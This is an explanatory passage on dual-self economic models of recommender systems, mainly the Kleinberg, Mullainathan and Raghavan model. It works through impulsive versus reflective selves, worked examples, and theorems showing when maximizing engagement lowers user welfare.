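# Dual-self models of recommender systems: when engagement and user welfare move in opposite directions

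## Why platforms read behaviour as preference, and what two selves change

A recommender system is software that selects which videos, posts or products a person sees next on an online platform. Dual-self models of these systems are mathematical models in which the user has two conflicting sets of preferences. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and carries on to the next without weighing the consequences. The reflective self looks ahead, and the models use its valuation to measure how well the platform serves the user. "Utility" means the reflective self's net gain from using the platform over spending the same time elsewhere. "Engagement" means user behaviour the platform can measure, such as clicks, viewing time or session length. The central result is that engagement and utility can move in opposite directions, so a platform may make its users worse off by giving them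 more of what they respond to.

### Learning from clicks and viewing time

Engineers train a recommender on records of past behaviour. For each user and item, a statistical model estimates how likely the user is to click, watch, like or comment. The platform shows the items with the highest scores, logs what the user does next, and adds the log to the data for the next round of training. Many systems also use collaborative filtering, which recommends items that people with similar records have chosen.

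Platforms describe their own systems in these terms. Meta's engineering post *Friend Bubbles* (2026), about a Facebook Reels feature that surfaces videos friends have interacted with, gives a ranking formula that uses watch time, comments, likes and the probability that a user will engage with a video. Data on how people respond then feeds back into training. The social network X released its feed code in January 2026. According to PPC Land's trade-press report *X's algorithm source code drops*, the system ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement instead of hand-designed features.

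Platforms have changed which behaviour they count over the years. *Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how AI agents may alter users' relations with platforms, recounts that YouTube's early recommender relied mainly on click-through rate, the share of people who click on an item when they see it. This rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles. On one account, YouTube moved to watch time because it looked like a better guide, since viewers who have been misled can leave. Other platforms ended up with a similar mix of dwell time, completion rate, shares and comments. By then, the technical literature had argued in general for such signals because people produce far more of them than star ratings, nobody has to guess what three stars means to a particular user, and they capture what people do rather than what they say.

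Platforms that read behaviour as preference rely on an assumption economists call revealed preference. If someone chooses A when B was also available, she is assumed to prefer A to B. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) splits the form of this assumption used in standard recommender design into two premises. Each user has a single utility function, which gives the benefit she derives from any option, and she always picks the option with the highest utility. If both premises hold, an engineer who can accurately predict a user's choices also knows what is good for her.

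Engineers know that behaviour is a noisy signal. A long video collects more seconds of viewing than a short one even if people like both equally, and *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on short-video recommendation, reviews several corrections for this. Some compare a viewer's watch time with the time expected for that user and video, and others subtract the seconds that pass before a viewer realises the video is of no interest. These corrections give a more accurate record of what viewers chose to do, but they still rely on revealed preference, which treats those choices as evidence of what viewers wanted. The dual-self objection is to that inference, so it would apply even if the record were perfect.

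### The host and the bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the best-known statement of that objection. Before she knows it, a guest at a party has eaten nearly all the potato chips in the bowl in front of her. The host concludes that she likes chips and refills the bowl. He may be right, but she may also be hoping that he will move the bowl, because she knows she will keep eating while it is in front of her. In that case his kindness makes things worse, and watching what she eats more closely makes him more confident in his mistake.

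The host doesn't have to be greedy to make this mistake, and he has no stake in selling chips. He sees that the guest ate the chips and concludes that she wants more. Whether he is wrong depends on the food, since the same guest might be glad to see him refill a bowl of salad. It also depends on the guest, since some people cannot stop eating nuts and others can. A host who understood this would still serve chips, but he would try to learn which foods cause the problem and, for those, put less weight on how fast the bowl empties.

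Kleinberg and colleagues describe two ways in which a platform is worse placed than a host or a restaurant. A restaurant knows roughly what its dishes contain, whereas a platform seldom observes how much its users gain from what they watch. A platform also chooses from an immense and constantly changing stock of content, so its optimization resembles that of a host who could engineer chips to maximize how many the guest eats. Counting consumption still works well for some content. In an example from a conference poster by Kleinberg and colleagues, the calculus tutorial with the most views may simply be the best one, but clickbait also gets views.

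The chip bowl is a thought experiment, but field data show similar gaps between plans and choices. Anwar and colleagues cite a study of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, in which Milkman and her co-authors compared the order in which customers rented films with the order in which they returned them. They found that what people had put in their queues differed from what they watched. This is good evidence against a single utility function, but it does not settle which of the two orderings customers ought to have followed. Dual-self models assume that they should have followed the reflective self's.

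### Where the two selves come from

Economists modelled people as divided selves for decades before anyone applied such models to recommenders, often to explain why people restrict their own choices. Standard consumer theory implies that people can't gain by removing their own options, yet for years Americans put money into Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid no interest and looked worse on paper than an ordinary savings account. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) explained such behaviour in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, a working paper that led to a journal article of the same title in 1981. They treated a person as an organization with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls consumption in its own period and cares only about immediate satisfaction. The planner has preferences over the satisfaction of all the doers, so it faces the problems of a manager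 whose staff have their own aims. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed the planner-doer model among Thaler's contributions in its background paper for his Nobel prize.

One of their examples illustrates an assumption that the recommender models inherit, that one set of a person's preferences is the right one. A man prefers fish at three in the afternoon but knows he will prefer meat at dinner time. This predictable change of taste gives him no reason to buy fish in the afternoon. He has a reason to commit to fish in advance only if he regards his afternoon preference as the right one, as a diner might regard her earlier preference if she knows that hunger and the smell of the kitchen always make her order too much. Two sets of preferences are therefore not enough to show that someone has consumed too much without a judgement about which set counts.

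A second line of work dispenses with the planner and looks for the conflict in how people weigh time. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, and O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, both use a formula with two parameters. From today's standpoint, a stream of satisfactions u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on is worth

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

Here δ represents ordinary patience, and β, when it is below 1, discounts everything that is not happening now. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this present bias. In their example, a person chooses between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.8. On 1 February both dates are in the future, so the hours count as 5.6 and 6.4, and she chooses 1 April. When 1 April arrives, the seven hours count in full and the eight still count as only 6.4, so she puts the work off, even though only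 the date has changed.

Laibson treats such a consumer as a sequence of selves, each in charge for one period. In his model, the present self can constrain the next by holding houses, pensions and other assets that are slow to sell. Financial innovation that makes wealth easier to spend can therefore leave people worse off.

O'Donoghue and Rabin mainly add an account of what people know about themselves. A *sophisticated* person knows exactly what her future selves will prefer, while a *naive* person believes they will want what she wants now. Someone who checks into an alcohol clinic must be at least partly sophisticated, since a naive drinker would see no need for it. A smoker who is always sure he will quit tomorrow is partly naive. They suspect that most people are a mixture. Self-knowledge protects people from putting off unpleasant tasks, but it may not help when the reward is immediate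 and the cost comes later, because a sophisticated person may reason that she is bound to give in eventually and so may as well give in now.

In *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) restore a single patient self and pair it with a sequence of short-run selves that care only about the present. Both kinds of self value the outcome of a given moment in the same way and differ only over the future. The patient self can always get its way by changing what the short-run self wants, but doing so lowers the utility of both. Because the patient self can gain control by giving up some utility, the conflict between the selves reduces to one ordinary optimization problem. Fudenberg and Levine add that the "selves" can be read as two interacting subsystems of one person.

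Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do without a second self altogether. Their decision-maker has one consistent set of preferences, defined over menus. Each dish has a value u, which is how she ranks it when there is nothing else to choose, and a pull v, which is how much it tempts her. A menu A is worth

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the dishes on the menu. She picks the dish with the highest sum of u and v, and pays a cost equal to the gap in pull between the most tempting dish and the one she picks. Suppose a vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and a hamburger has u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. With both on the menu she still orders the vegetarian dish, but resisting costs her 5 and the menu is worth 5. Raise the hamburger's pull to 8 and she orders it, and the menu is worth 4, exactly what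 it would be worth if the hamburger were the only dish.

The recommender models borrow from all of these. Anwar and colleagues follow Gul and Pesendorfer. They give each item a value to the user and a separate pull, and take no position on whether she has more than one self. Kleinberg and colleagues keep two selves, system 1 and system 2. Their system 2 is sophisticated, meaning that it foresees what system 1 will do and can decide to stay off the platform for that reason, but it cannot regain control once an item has caught system 1's interest. This model gives the user less control than Fudenberg and Levine's does, and it explains how someone can understand her own weakness perfectly and still stay too long.

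The names recall the psychology of dual processing, popularised by Daniel Kahneman, which contrasts fast, automatic thinking with slow, effortful thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose the terms because they are evocative and do not rely on the psychological associations. Other writers do rely on them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), for example, claims that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional processes, especially where people consume a lot of content. The formal models do not require this empirical claim. They make only the weaker assumption that some decisions to continue are not controlled by the self whose benefit the models measure.

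### A platform that means well

Critics of social media usually blame the business model, in which platforms sell advertising and profit from attention whether or not it does the user any good. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately set this explanation aside by assuming that the platform's only aim is to make its users as happy as possible. They do not offer this as a description of real companies. The assumption isolates the damage that comes from the platform's picture of the user. They argue that such an account is needed even if profit is a large part of the problem, because regulators have to know which practices exploit which weaknesses. If the model is right, a platform that gave up advertising but kept learning from engagement would still have the problem of inferring what users want from what they do. So would an outsider with no commercial interest, such as the author of a browser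 plug-in that re-ranks a feed for the user's benefit, because the plug-in would have only the same clicks to go on.

A well-meaning platform cannot correct its picture of users' welfare because that welfare is not identifiable from their behaviour. A hidden quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value uniquely. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner orders lunch according to the sum of u and v. A dish with u = 10 and v = 0 has the same sum as one with u = 2 and v = 8, so a waiter who sees only her lunch orders cannot learn which dish is better for her, however many orders he sees.

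The waiter could detect the temptation by watching her choose, in the morning, between a restaurant that serves both dishes and one that serves only the first, but not by watching more lunches. Gul and Pesendorfer recover u and v from choices of this kind. A platform that records only clicks and viewing time has the waiter's problem, since it cannot tell whether sessions lengthen because the reflective self wants more of the content or because the impulsive self cannot resist it. Some platforms have begun to collect other kinds of evidence. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learns from surveys of what viewers are truly interested in, alongside their likes and watch time.

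## How a session unfolds when two selves share control

A session can last longer because the reflective self is interested or because the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model that gives each cause its own parameter and calculates what a visit is worth to the user. They presented it as a poster at the 2022 EC conference on economics and computation and published it in *Management Science* in September 2024. In the model, the user scrolls through a single feed, seeing one item at a time, such as a post or a video. After each item, she either goes on to the next or leaves.

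### One item at a time

Each item has a separate value for each self. The impulsive self responds first because it is faster. If the item has a positive value for it, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. If the value is zero or negative, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Only the sign of the impulsive self's value matters, so one number is enough to describe that self, the probability p that an item appeals to it. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content, as with potato chips that make people want one more.

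The reflective self needs three numbers. An item it wants is worth v̄ on average. The same time spent away from the platform would be worth W, the outside option, so each wanted item leaves the user better off by v̄ − W. Kleinberg and colleagues mostly set W to 1. This loses nothing, since only the ratio of v̄ to W affects her decisions. The remaining number is the span, q. After each item the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and with probability 1 − q it has had enough. From then on items are worth nothing to it, and each one still costs the user W because she could have been doing something else. (One sentence of the paper gives q as the chance of having had enough. This is a slip, and the formulas use 1 − q.)

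An appendix to the paper derives the coin toss after every item from a more natural account of how people lose interest. The user arrives with a limited capacity for content, and each item has a size that uses up some of it. She does not know her capacity until she has exceeded it. If capacities follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, an item of size s leaves her wanting more with probability e^(−s), however much she has already watched, and q is the average of e^(−s) over the items in the feed. The chance that she wants another item is 90 percent after an item of size 0.1 and about 14 percent after an item of size 2. A low span is therefore not bad in itself, because a video that fully answers her question is a large item and gives her no reason to want another.

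### The part she wants and the overrun

Kleinberg and colleagues divide a session into two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough. The user wants the first item with certainty, the second with probability q, the third with probability q² and so on, so the expected length of this phase is 1 + q + q² + …, or 1/(1 − q).

It makes no difference which self is in control during this phase, because both would continue. The chance that the reflective self will want another item is the same after each one. If it still wants more after fifty items, its prospects are the same as when the user opened the app, so a visit that was worth starting is still worth continuing. Each item brings an average net gain of v̄ − W, which makes the whole phase worth (v̄ − W)/(1 − q). This holds even if the items that appeal to the impulsive self tend to be the ones the reflective self values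 most, or least.

The second phase is the overrun, when the reflective self has had enough but the user may be unable to leave. If the last item she wanted also appealed to the impulsive self, she goes on to another, and she keeps going until an item doesn't appeal to that self. The overrun has at least one item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, so its expected length is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). She loses W on each item, so her expected loss in this phase is pW/(1 − p).

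Write S for the user's utility from a visit, T for the number of items she sees, and E for an average over many visits. Adding up the two phases gives

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), or 0 if this is negative,

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The formula for E[T] applies when she visits. When she stays away, T is 0.

Suppose v̄ = 3, W = 1, q = 0.5 and p = 0.5. The user wants two items on average and gains 2 from each, so the first phase is worth 4. The overrun lasts one item on average and lowers her utility by 1. Her expected utility is therefore 3, and she watches 3 items on average. In one visit with these totals, she watches a video and wants another. After the second she has had enough, but it appeals to her impulsive self, so she watches a third. She gets nothing out of the third, and it doesn't appeal to her impulsive self, so she closes the app.

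Individual visits vary widely around these averages. In half of them she watches at least one video more than she wants, because the last video she wants draws in her impulsive self half the time. If every video she wants is worth exactly 3, about one visit in fourteen leaves her worse off than if she had never opened the app. She often stays too long, but coming back is still worthwhile on average.

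The overrun in this example takes up a third of the session. The numbers are invented, but the proportion is close to an empirical estimate. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) fitted an economic model to an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They estimated that self-control problems caused 31 percent of the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Their model differs from the one described here and includes habit formation, which raises the figure, so they did not measure the overrun itself, but their estimate makes an overrun of this size plausible. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it. This is true of the user in the example, who loses a quarter of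 what her visit could have been worth to the overrun but still gains 3.

### Whether to visit, and what a longer session means

The zero in the formula for E[S] comes from a decision the user makes before she sees any item. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing that her impulsive self may keep her there. She visits only if her expected gain in the first phase is at least as large as her expected loss from the overrun.

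Content may fail this test because it is poor, with v̄ below W, but a user may also stay away from content she values highly. If p rises to 0.9 in the example and nothing else changes, the overrun averages nine items. She would gain 4 from a visit and lose 9, so she does better to stay away, even though every item she wants is worth three times the alternative.

For a user who does visit, the two formulas combine into one that shows how session length bears on utility:

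E[S] = v̄/(1 − q) − W × E[T].

The user gains v̄ from each item she wants and loses W for every item she sees. In this equation, time on the platform only lowers her utility, so a longer session goes with higher utility only if she wanted enough of the extra items.

If p is 0, she wanted every item she consumed, so there is no overrun and E[S] reduces to (v̄ − W) × E[T]. For a given v̄ and W, her utility is therefore proportional to the length of her session. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the session from 2 items to 4 and doubles her utility from 4 to 8, so a platform would be right to infer from the longer session that she was happier. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore regard engagement as a reasonable target for users who have no impulsive self, although they note that it can still mislead, for example when span rises and value falls.

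Starting again from p = 0 and q = 0.5, the platform could also double the session by raising p to two-thirds. The user would again see 4 items, but 2 would be overrun, and her utility would fall from 4 to 2. The content the platform selects determines which change occurs, and the platform records a session of 4 items in both cases.

### Interest that fades gradually

In the basic model, the reflective self gets an average value of v̄ from each item until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Kleinberg and colleagues also work out a version in which satisfaction fades at a steady rate. Counting items from 0, item t is worth γ^t × v̄ on average, where γ is below 1. With v̄ = 3 and γ = 0.8, the first six items are worth 3, 2.4, 1.92, 1.54, 1.23 and 0.98. If the outside option W is worth 1, a user with no impulsive self stops after the fifth item, because the sixth is worth less than W.

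A user with an impulsive self has to look further ahead. If she goes on to item t, she may not get another chance to leave for some time. On average 1/(1 − p) items pass before the reflective self regains control, at a cost of W each. Their combined value, allowing for the fading, averages γ^t × v̄/(1 − pγ). She goes on only if the value covers the cost, which means

γ^t × v̄/W ≥ (1 − pγ)/(1 − p).

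The right-hand side is 1 when p is 0 and grows as p grows, so the more moreish the content, the more the next item must be worth before she will risk it. The left-hand side shrinks with every item. There is therefore a last item, t*, that she would choose to see. It is the largest whole number t that satisfies the condition, or

t* = log[W(1 − pγ)/(v̄(1 − p))] / log γ, rounded down.

She always goes on as far as item t*, whichever self is in control. After it, she leaves as soon as the reflective self gets the chance. If t* is negative, she does not visit at all. Otherwise the averages are

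E[T] = t* + 1/(1 − p),

E[S] = v̄ × [(1 − γ^t*)/(1 − γ) + γ^t*/(1 − pγ)] − W × E[T].

The first fraction in the square brackets counts the items before t*, and the second counts t* and the items after it. Unlike in the basic model, the items she sees after t* are still worth something to her, though each is worth less than the one before. The table gives the results for v̄ = 3, W = 1 and γ = 0.8.

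| Moreishness p | Last item she would choose, t* | Expected session (items) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

When p is 0.6, this user leaves after the fourth item if she can, even though the fifth would be worth 1.23 to her and her time is worth only 1. She leaves because she might not be able to stop after the fifth. In the basic model, a user who still wants more always stays.

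Her sessions also don't lengthen steadily as the content becomes more moreish. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 she decides to stop one item earlier, and the average session drops from 6 items to 5.5. Her utility doesn't jump, because at the value of p where t* changes, she is indifferent between continuing and leaving. A platform that raised p gradually would therefore record a sudden fall in viewing without a sudden fall in her utility. Between these falls, session length rises with p while utility declines, much as in the basic model. Kleinberg and colleagues call the two versions qualitatively similar and use the simpler one for the rest of their analysis.

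### What the assumptions exclude

The formulas require p, q and v̄ to stay constant throughout the session. Kleinberg and colleagues ensure this by assuming that items are independent and identically distributed, so each is a fresh draw from the same pool. This excludes feeds that put their most gripping posts at the top, which they acknowledge rankings may well do. They argue that the difference is small if sessions are short compared with the stock of eligible content, which can be true even of sessions that feel far too long to the user. The assumption also excludes streaks, where getting caught by one item makes the user more likely to be caught by the next, as in a serial whose episodes all end on a cliffhanger.

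In a later model, presented in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), the reflective self decides whether to engage with a piece of content and the impulsive self determines for how long. The analysis of what is best for the user and for the algorithm depends only on the average length, which suggests that the constant chance of stopping in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is partly a convenience. The later model reduces to theirs if the length follows a geometric distribution, where the chance of stopping is the same at every step.

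They also assume that the platform does not update the feed during a session. A feed that adapted while the user scrolled could learn which videos held her attention and show her more like them, which would raise p as the session went on. The effect on the overrun could be large, because p/(1 − p) grows quickly with p. At p = 0.5 the overrun averages one item, but if p had risen to 0.8 by the time she wanted to stop, it would average four.

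In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, one visit does not affect the next. They point out that moreishness therefore covers only part of what economists mean by addiction. In formal models of addictive substances, past consumption also changes how much the user will gain from the substance later and how she will feel without it. Allcott and colleagues found evidence that social media use is habit-forming, which the model leaves out.

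The most important assumption for the user's welfare is that she correctly predicts, on average, what a visit is worth, though she does not have to know p, q or v̄. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's terms she is sophisticated, which is why expected utility never falls below zero in the model. A naive user who ignored the overrun would visit whenever v̄ was above W. With p at 0.9 in the example, she would expect to gain 4 from each visit but would lose 5 on average. In the basic model, a platform therefore cannot make users worse off than if they had never visited, but it can if people underestimate how long they will stay.

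Allcott and colleagues have some evidence on how accurately people predict their own use. In surveys three weeks apart, they reminded participants of their recent use and asked how much they would use the six kinds of app in the next period. The control group guessed too low in every survey, by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. The error is small, but time spent is easier to predict than what that time will be worth. The participants were adults who had volunteered for a study in 2020. Allcott and colleagues note in the 2026 brief that platforms have changed considerably since then, especially with the growth of short-form video, so people's predictions may now be better or worse.

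If errors are still that small, they make little difference to most visits. A user who underestimates a three-item session by 4 percent leaves out about an eighth of an item, and values the visit at 3.12 instead of 3. The mistake can change her decision only if the visit was worth almost nothing, but a platform that selects content for engagement tends to push its users towards that point.

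## When the most engaging content is the least valuable

How far a platform can push its users towards visits that are barely worth making depends on the content available to it. The platform can't directly set the content's moreishness, span or value. It sets things it can observe, such as the length and topic of videos or the weights in a ranking formula, and each setting produces some combination of p, q and v̄ that it doesn't see. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of all combinations a platform can produce its content manifold. In mathematics a manifold is usually a smooth curve or surface, but here it can also be a few separate points.

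They extend their comparison of chips and salad to content manifolds. A cook who kept whichever recipe people ate most of might end up with healthy salads and unhealthy sweets. Similarly, a platform can run A/B tests, which show different versions of a feed to randomly chosen groups of users, and keep the version with the longest sessions. Each test can move the platform to a point on its manifold where sessions are longer, but the user's utility may be higher or lower.

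### Three ways to lengthen a session

Kleinberg and colleagues give three examples in which the platform moves along a line on its manifold as a single number, z, changes. In each, the platform starts with content that doesn't tempt the impulsive self and is worth the user's time. At the starting values v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the user sees 2 items on average and her utility is 4.

In Example 1, the content improves as z increases. Moreishness stays at 0, while span is q = 0.5 + z and value is v̄ = 3 + z, with z below 0.5. Raising z from 0 to 0.3 increases the average session from 2 items to 5 and the user's utility from 4 to 11.5. She stays longer because there is more that she wants, so a platform that picks the z with the longest sessions also picks the one that is best for her.

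In Example 2, the content becomes harder to leave, with p = z, while span and value keep their starting values. Every additional item is overrun and lowers her utility by W. With these numbers, E[S] = 6 − E[T], so her utility falls by exactly as much as her session grows. At p = 0.75 she sees 5 items on average and gains 1. At p = 0.8 she sees 6 and gains nothing. At any higher p she would lose by visiting, so she stays away and engagement drops to zero.

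The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Proposition 3.1 states that when only moreishness varies, the p that maximizes engagement gives the user a utility of zero. To prove it, note first that E[T] rises with p as long as she visits, since its derivative, 1/(1 − p)², is positive. Now take any p at which she still gains from a visit. Her utility changes smoothly with p, so the platform can raise p slightly without driving her away, and her sessions get longer. That p therefore did not maximize engagement. The maximum must be where she has no gain left, which is where her gain from the items she wants, (v̄ − W)/(1 − q), equals her loss from the overrun, pW/(1 − p). Solving for p gives

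p = 1 − W / [(v̄ − W)/(1 − q) + W],

which is 1 − 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8 in the example. The proof assumes that she visits when she is indifferent. If she stayed away instead, engagement would have no maximum, but the platform could bring p as close to 0.8 as it liked and her utility as close to zero.

The result also holds in the version of the model where interest fades gradually, at least with the numbers used earlier. Engagement then peaks at p ≈ 0.91, where sessions last 11 items and utility is zero.

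In Example 2, sessions lengthen at every step, and by more each time, until one further small step makes the user quit. A platform that took longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction could not explain why she left. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and link it to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who they say are often the heaviest users. They present this as a familiar observation and give no data for it. In the model, the user quits because the last step lowers the value of a visit from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

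She could also leave because her outside option W had improved. At p = 0 she would stop visiting only if W rose from 1 to above 3, but at p = 0.75 she would stop if it rose above 1.2. A platform that has maximized engagement in this way therefore has users who have long sessions but would quit if their outside options improved slightly.

Example 3 assumes that moreishness and value rise together, because content that tempts the impulsive self is often more enjoyable for the reflective self too. Let p = z and v̄ = 3 + 2z, while q stays at 0.5. Her utility is then 4 + 4z − z/(1 − z). Its slope, 4 − 1/(1 − z)², is positive below z = 0.5 and negative above it. The table compares this example with Example 2. Sessions are the same length in both, because the items' value affects whether she visits but not how long she stays.

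| Moreishness p | Session if she visits (items) | Utility if v̄ stays at 3 | Utility if v̄ = 3 + 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 9.3 | stays away | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 11 | stays away | stays away |

In Example 3, some moreishness is good for the user. Her utility peaks at 5 when p is 0.5, and she is no worse off than at the start until p passes 0.75. Engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.88, where she sees 9.5 items and gains nothing. The items she wants are worth more here than at any lower p, averaging 4.8 each compared with 4 at her utility peak. But she wants only 2 of the 9.5, and the other 7.5 are overrun. The most engaging content is "least valuable" in the sense that the visit as a whole is worth least.

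Proposition 3.2 generalizes this example to v̄ = v₀ + kp for any positive k. As printed, it places the utility peak strictly between 0 and 1, but this holds only if k is greater than W(1 − q). The proof also covers the other case, in which utility is highest at p = 0. As p first rises above 0, each of the 1/(1 − q) items she wants gains value at the rate k, while the overrun lowers her utility at the rate W. In the example, W(1 − q) is 0.5 and k is 2, so a little moreishness raises her utility. If k were 0.4, any moreishness would make her worse off.

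### Different peaks, or the worst content she will accept

Examples 2 and 3 support two claims. The weaker claim is that engagement and utility peak at different content, so a platform that maximizes engagement provides less utility than it could. The stronger claim is that such a platform serves the worst content the user will still accept, so she gains nothing from visiting.

Engagement and user utility peak at different points as long as the platform has some content that the user will accept and that keeps her longer than the content that is best for her. The stronger claim, that the most engaging content leaves her with no net benefit, requires more. Wherever she still gains from a visit, the manifold has to include content that would keep her longer without driving her away. If the platform had only three feeds, with p at 0, 0.5 and 0.9 and everything else as in Example 2, it would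 choose p = 0.5. Her utility would then be 3, a quarter below the maximum of 4.

Suppose instead that p can take any value up to 0.6, perhaps because the platform has no content that is more moreish. In Example 2 the platform would choose p = 0.6, and her utility would be 2.5. In Example 3 it would also choose 0.6, but her utility would be 4.9, just below her peak of 5 and well above the 4 she had at p = 0. Maximizing engagement would therefore leave her better off than p = 0 in Example 3, even though engagement and utility still peak at different values of p.

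Platforms mix content from many sources, such as sports highlights and science videos, which is one reason to expect few gaps in a manifold. By Proposition 3.3, a feed that draws each item from source i with probability aᵢ behaves like a single source whose p, q and v̄ are the averages of the sources' values, weighted by aᵢ. The user decides whether to go on to the next item before she learns what it is like, so her decisions depend on what it is like on average.

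A platform with two sources can therefore reach every point between them by mixing their items. Suppose both have v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5, but one has p = 0 and the other, more gripping, has p = 0.95. The user would refuse a feed of only gripping items, since she would gain 4 from the items she wants and lose 19 in the overrun. If the platform mixes in the other source until gripping items make up about 84 percent of the feed, p falls to 0.8 and she is just willing to visit, though she gains nothing overall. The calmer items benefit the platform because she would not visit without them.

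The averages give the exact expected length of the part of the session she wants, but not always of the overrun. An overrun starts only if the last item she wanted also appealed to her impulsive self, and that item is more likely to come from a source with a low span, whose items are more likely to satisfy her. In an equal mix of two sources, one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9 and the other with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, both averages are 0.5. This implies an overrun of one item, but the actual average is about half an item. If the q values are swapped, so that the more moreish source has the lower span, the average overrun is about one and a half items. The proposition is exact when moreishness and span are unrelated across sources, and an approximation otherwise.

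Personalization also makes the stronger claim more plausible. Users differ in how else they could spend their time, so a single feed for everyone takes away all the gain only from users on the verge of leaving. If the platform could tune p separately for each user, it would bring every user to that point.

The analysis so far treats the manifold as fixed, but creators change what they make in response to what a platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can put effort into quality or into gaming tricks that only raise engagement. If all users are alike, recommending content by engagement never leaves them better off than recommending at random. Under random recommendations, creators put no effort into their content, and if users would still benefit from that content, recommending by engagement leaves them strictly worse off. With two types of user, the comparison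 can go either way. Creators' responses can therefore make engagement a worse target than it would be with a fixed stock of content, but they don't always do so.

### What every disagreement requires

Whatever the shape of the manifold, engagement and utility can come apart in only two ways. Let p_S, q_S and v̄_S describe the content that is best for the user, and p_T, q_T and v̄_T the most engaging content she will accept. Suppose the two strictly disagree, which means that the most engaging content gives her longer sessions and lower utility. Theorem 4.1 states that at least one of these conditions must then hold:

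- p_T > p_S, so the most engaging content is more moreish;
- q_T > q_S and v̄_T < v̄_S, so it has a higher span but a lower value.

To prove this, suppose that the most engaging content is not more moreish. Its overrun is then no longer than that of the user's best content, and yet its sessions are longer. The additional length must come from the items she wants, so 1/(1 − q_T) is greater than 1/(1 − q_S), and q_T is greater than q_S. She also loses no more in the overrun, and yet her utility is lower. Her gain from the items she wants must therefore be smaller:

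(v̄_T − W)/(1 − q_T) < (v̄_S − W)/(1 − q_S).

She wants more items of the most engaging content than of her best content, so her total gain from the most engaging content can be smaller only if she gains less per item. Therefore v̄_T is below v̄_S, which completes the proof.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe the two cases as content that hooks the user and content that takes her longer to do what she came to do. The proof relies only on the differences in session length and utility, so neither piece of content has to be the best or the most engaging on the manifold. It therefore also applies to an A/B test between two feeds that both benefit the user. If the feed with the longer sessions is worse for her, it is either more moreish, or higher in span and lower in value.

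The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Content can be more moreish and also better for the user, as in Example 3, where moving from p = 0 to p = 0.5 raises both engagement and utility. If the manifold ended at p = 0.5, its most moreish content would be both the most engaging and the best for her. Higher span with lower value can be harmless too. Content with p = 0, q = 0.5 and v̄ = 3 gives a utility of 4 over 2 items. Raising q to 0.8 and lowering v̄ to 2.5 lengthens sessions to 5 items and increases utility to 7.5. With q at 0.8, the change benefits her as long as v̄ stays above 1.8. If v̄ fell to 1.5, she would still see 5 items but her utility would be only 2.5. An engineer who discovered that longer sessions had come with more moreish content would have a reason to investigate, but wouldn't yet know that users were worse off.

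Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which a platform can safely maximize engagement. Suppose that no content on the manifold has moreishness above m, and that the value of all of it lies within d of some figure v₀. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that

utility at the engagement maximum ≥ best possible utility − 2d × (session length at the utility maximum) − m(v₀ + d)/(1 − m).

The term with d covers the loss if the platform chooses items of lower value. The values of any two items on the manifold differ by less than 2d, so the user may lose up to that much on each item she wants. The last term covers moreishness, which can replace at most m/(1 − m) of the items she wants with overrun items. With each replacement, she loses the gain of v̄ − W on an item she wanted and another W on the overrun item, for a total of v̄, which can't exceed v₀ + d.

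Suppose the content that is best for her has p = 0, q = 0.75 and v̄ = 3, so that she sees 4 items and gets a utility of 8. If v₀ is 3 and d and m are both 0.1, a platform that maximizes engagement leaves her with at least 8 − 0.8 − 0.34, or about 6.9, which is about 86 percent of what she could have had. If m rises to 0.5, the guarantee falls to 4.1. If m rises to 0.8, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees her nothing, since she can always get zero by staying away.

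The theorem doesn't limit how much span may vary. Engagement works well when content differs mainly in how long people go on wanting it, and Kleinberg and colleagues call a manifold of such content "salad"-like. The difficulty for a platform is that it doesn't observe the quantities that m and d limit.

### Losing value without an impulsive self

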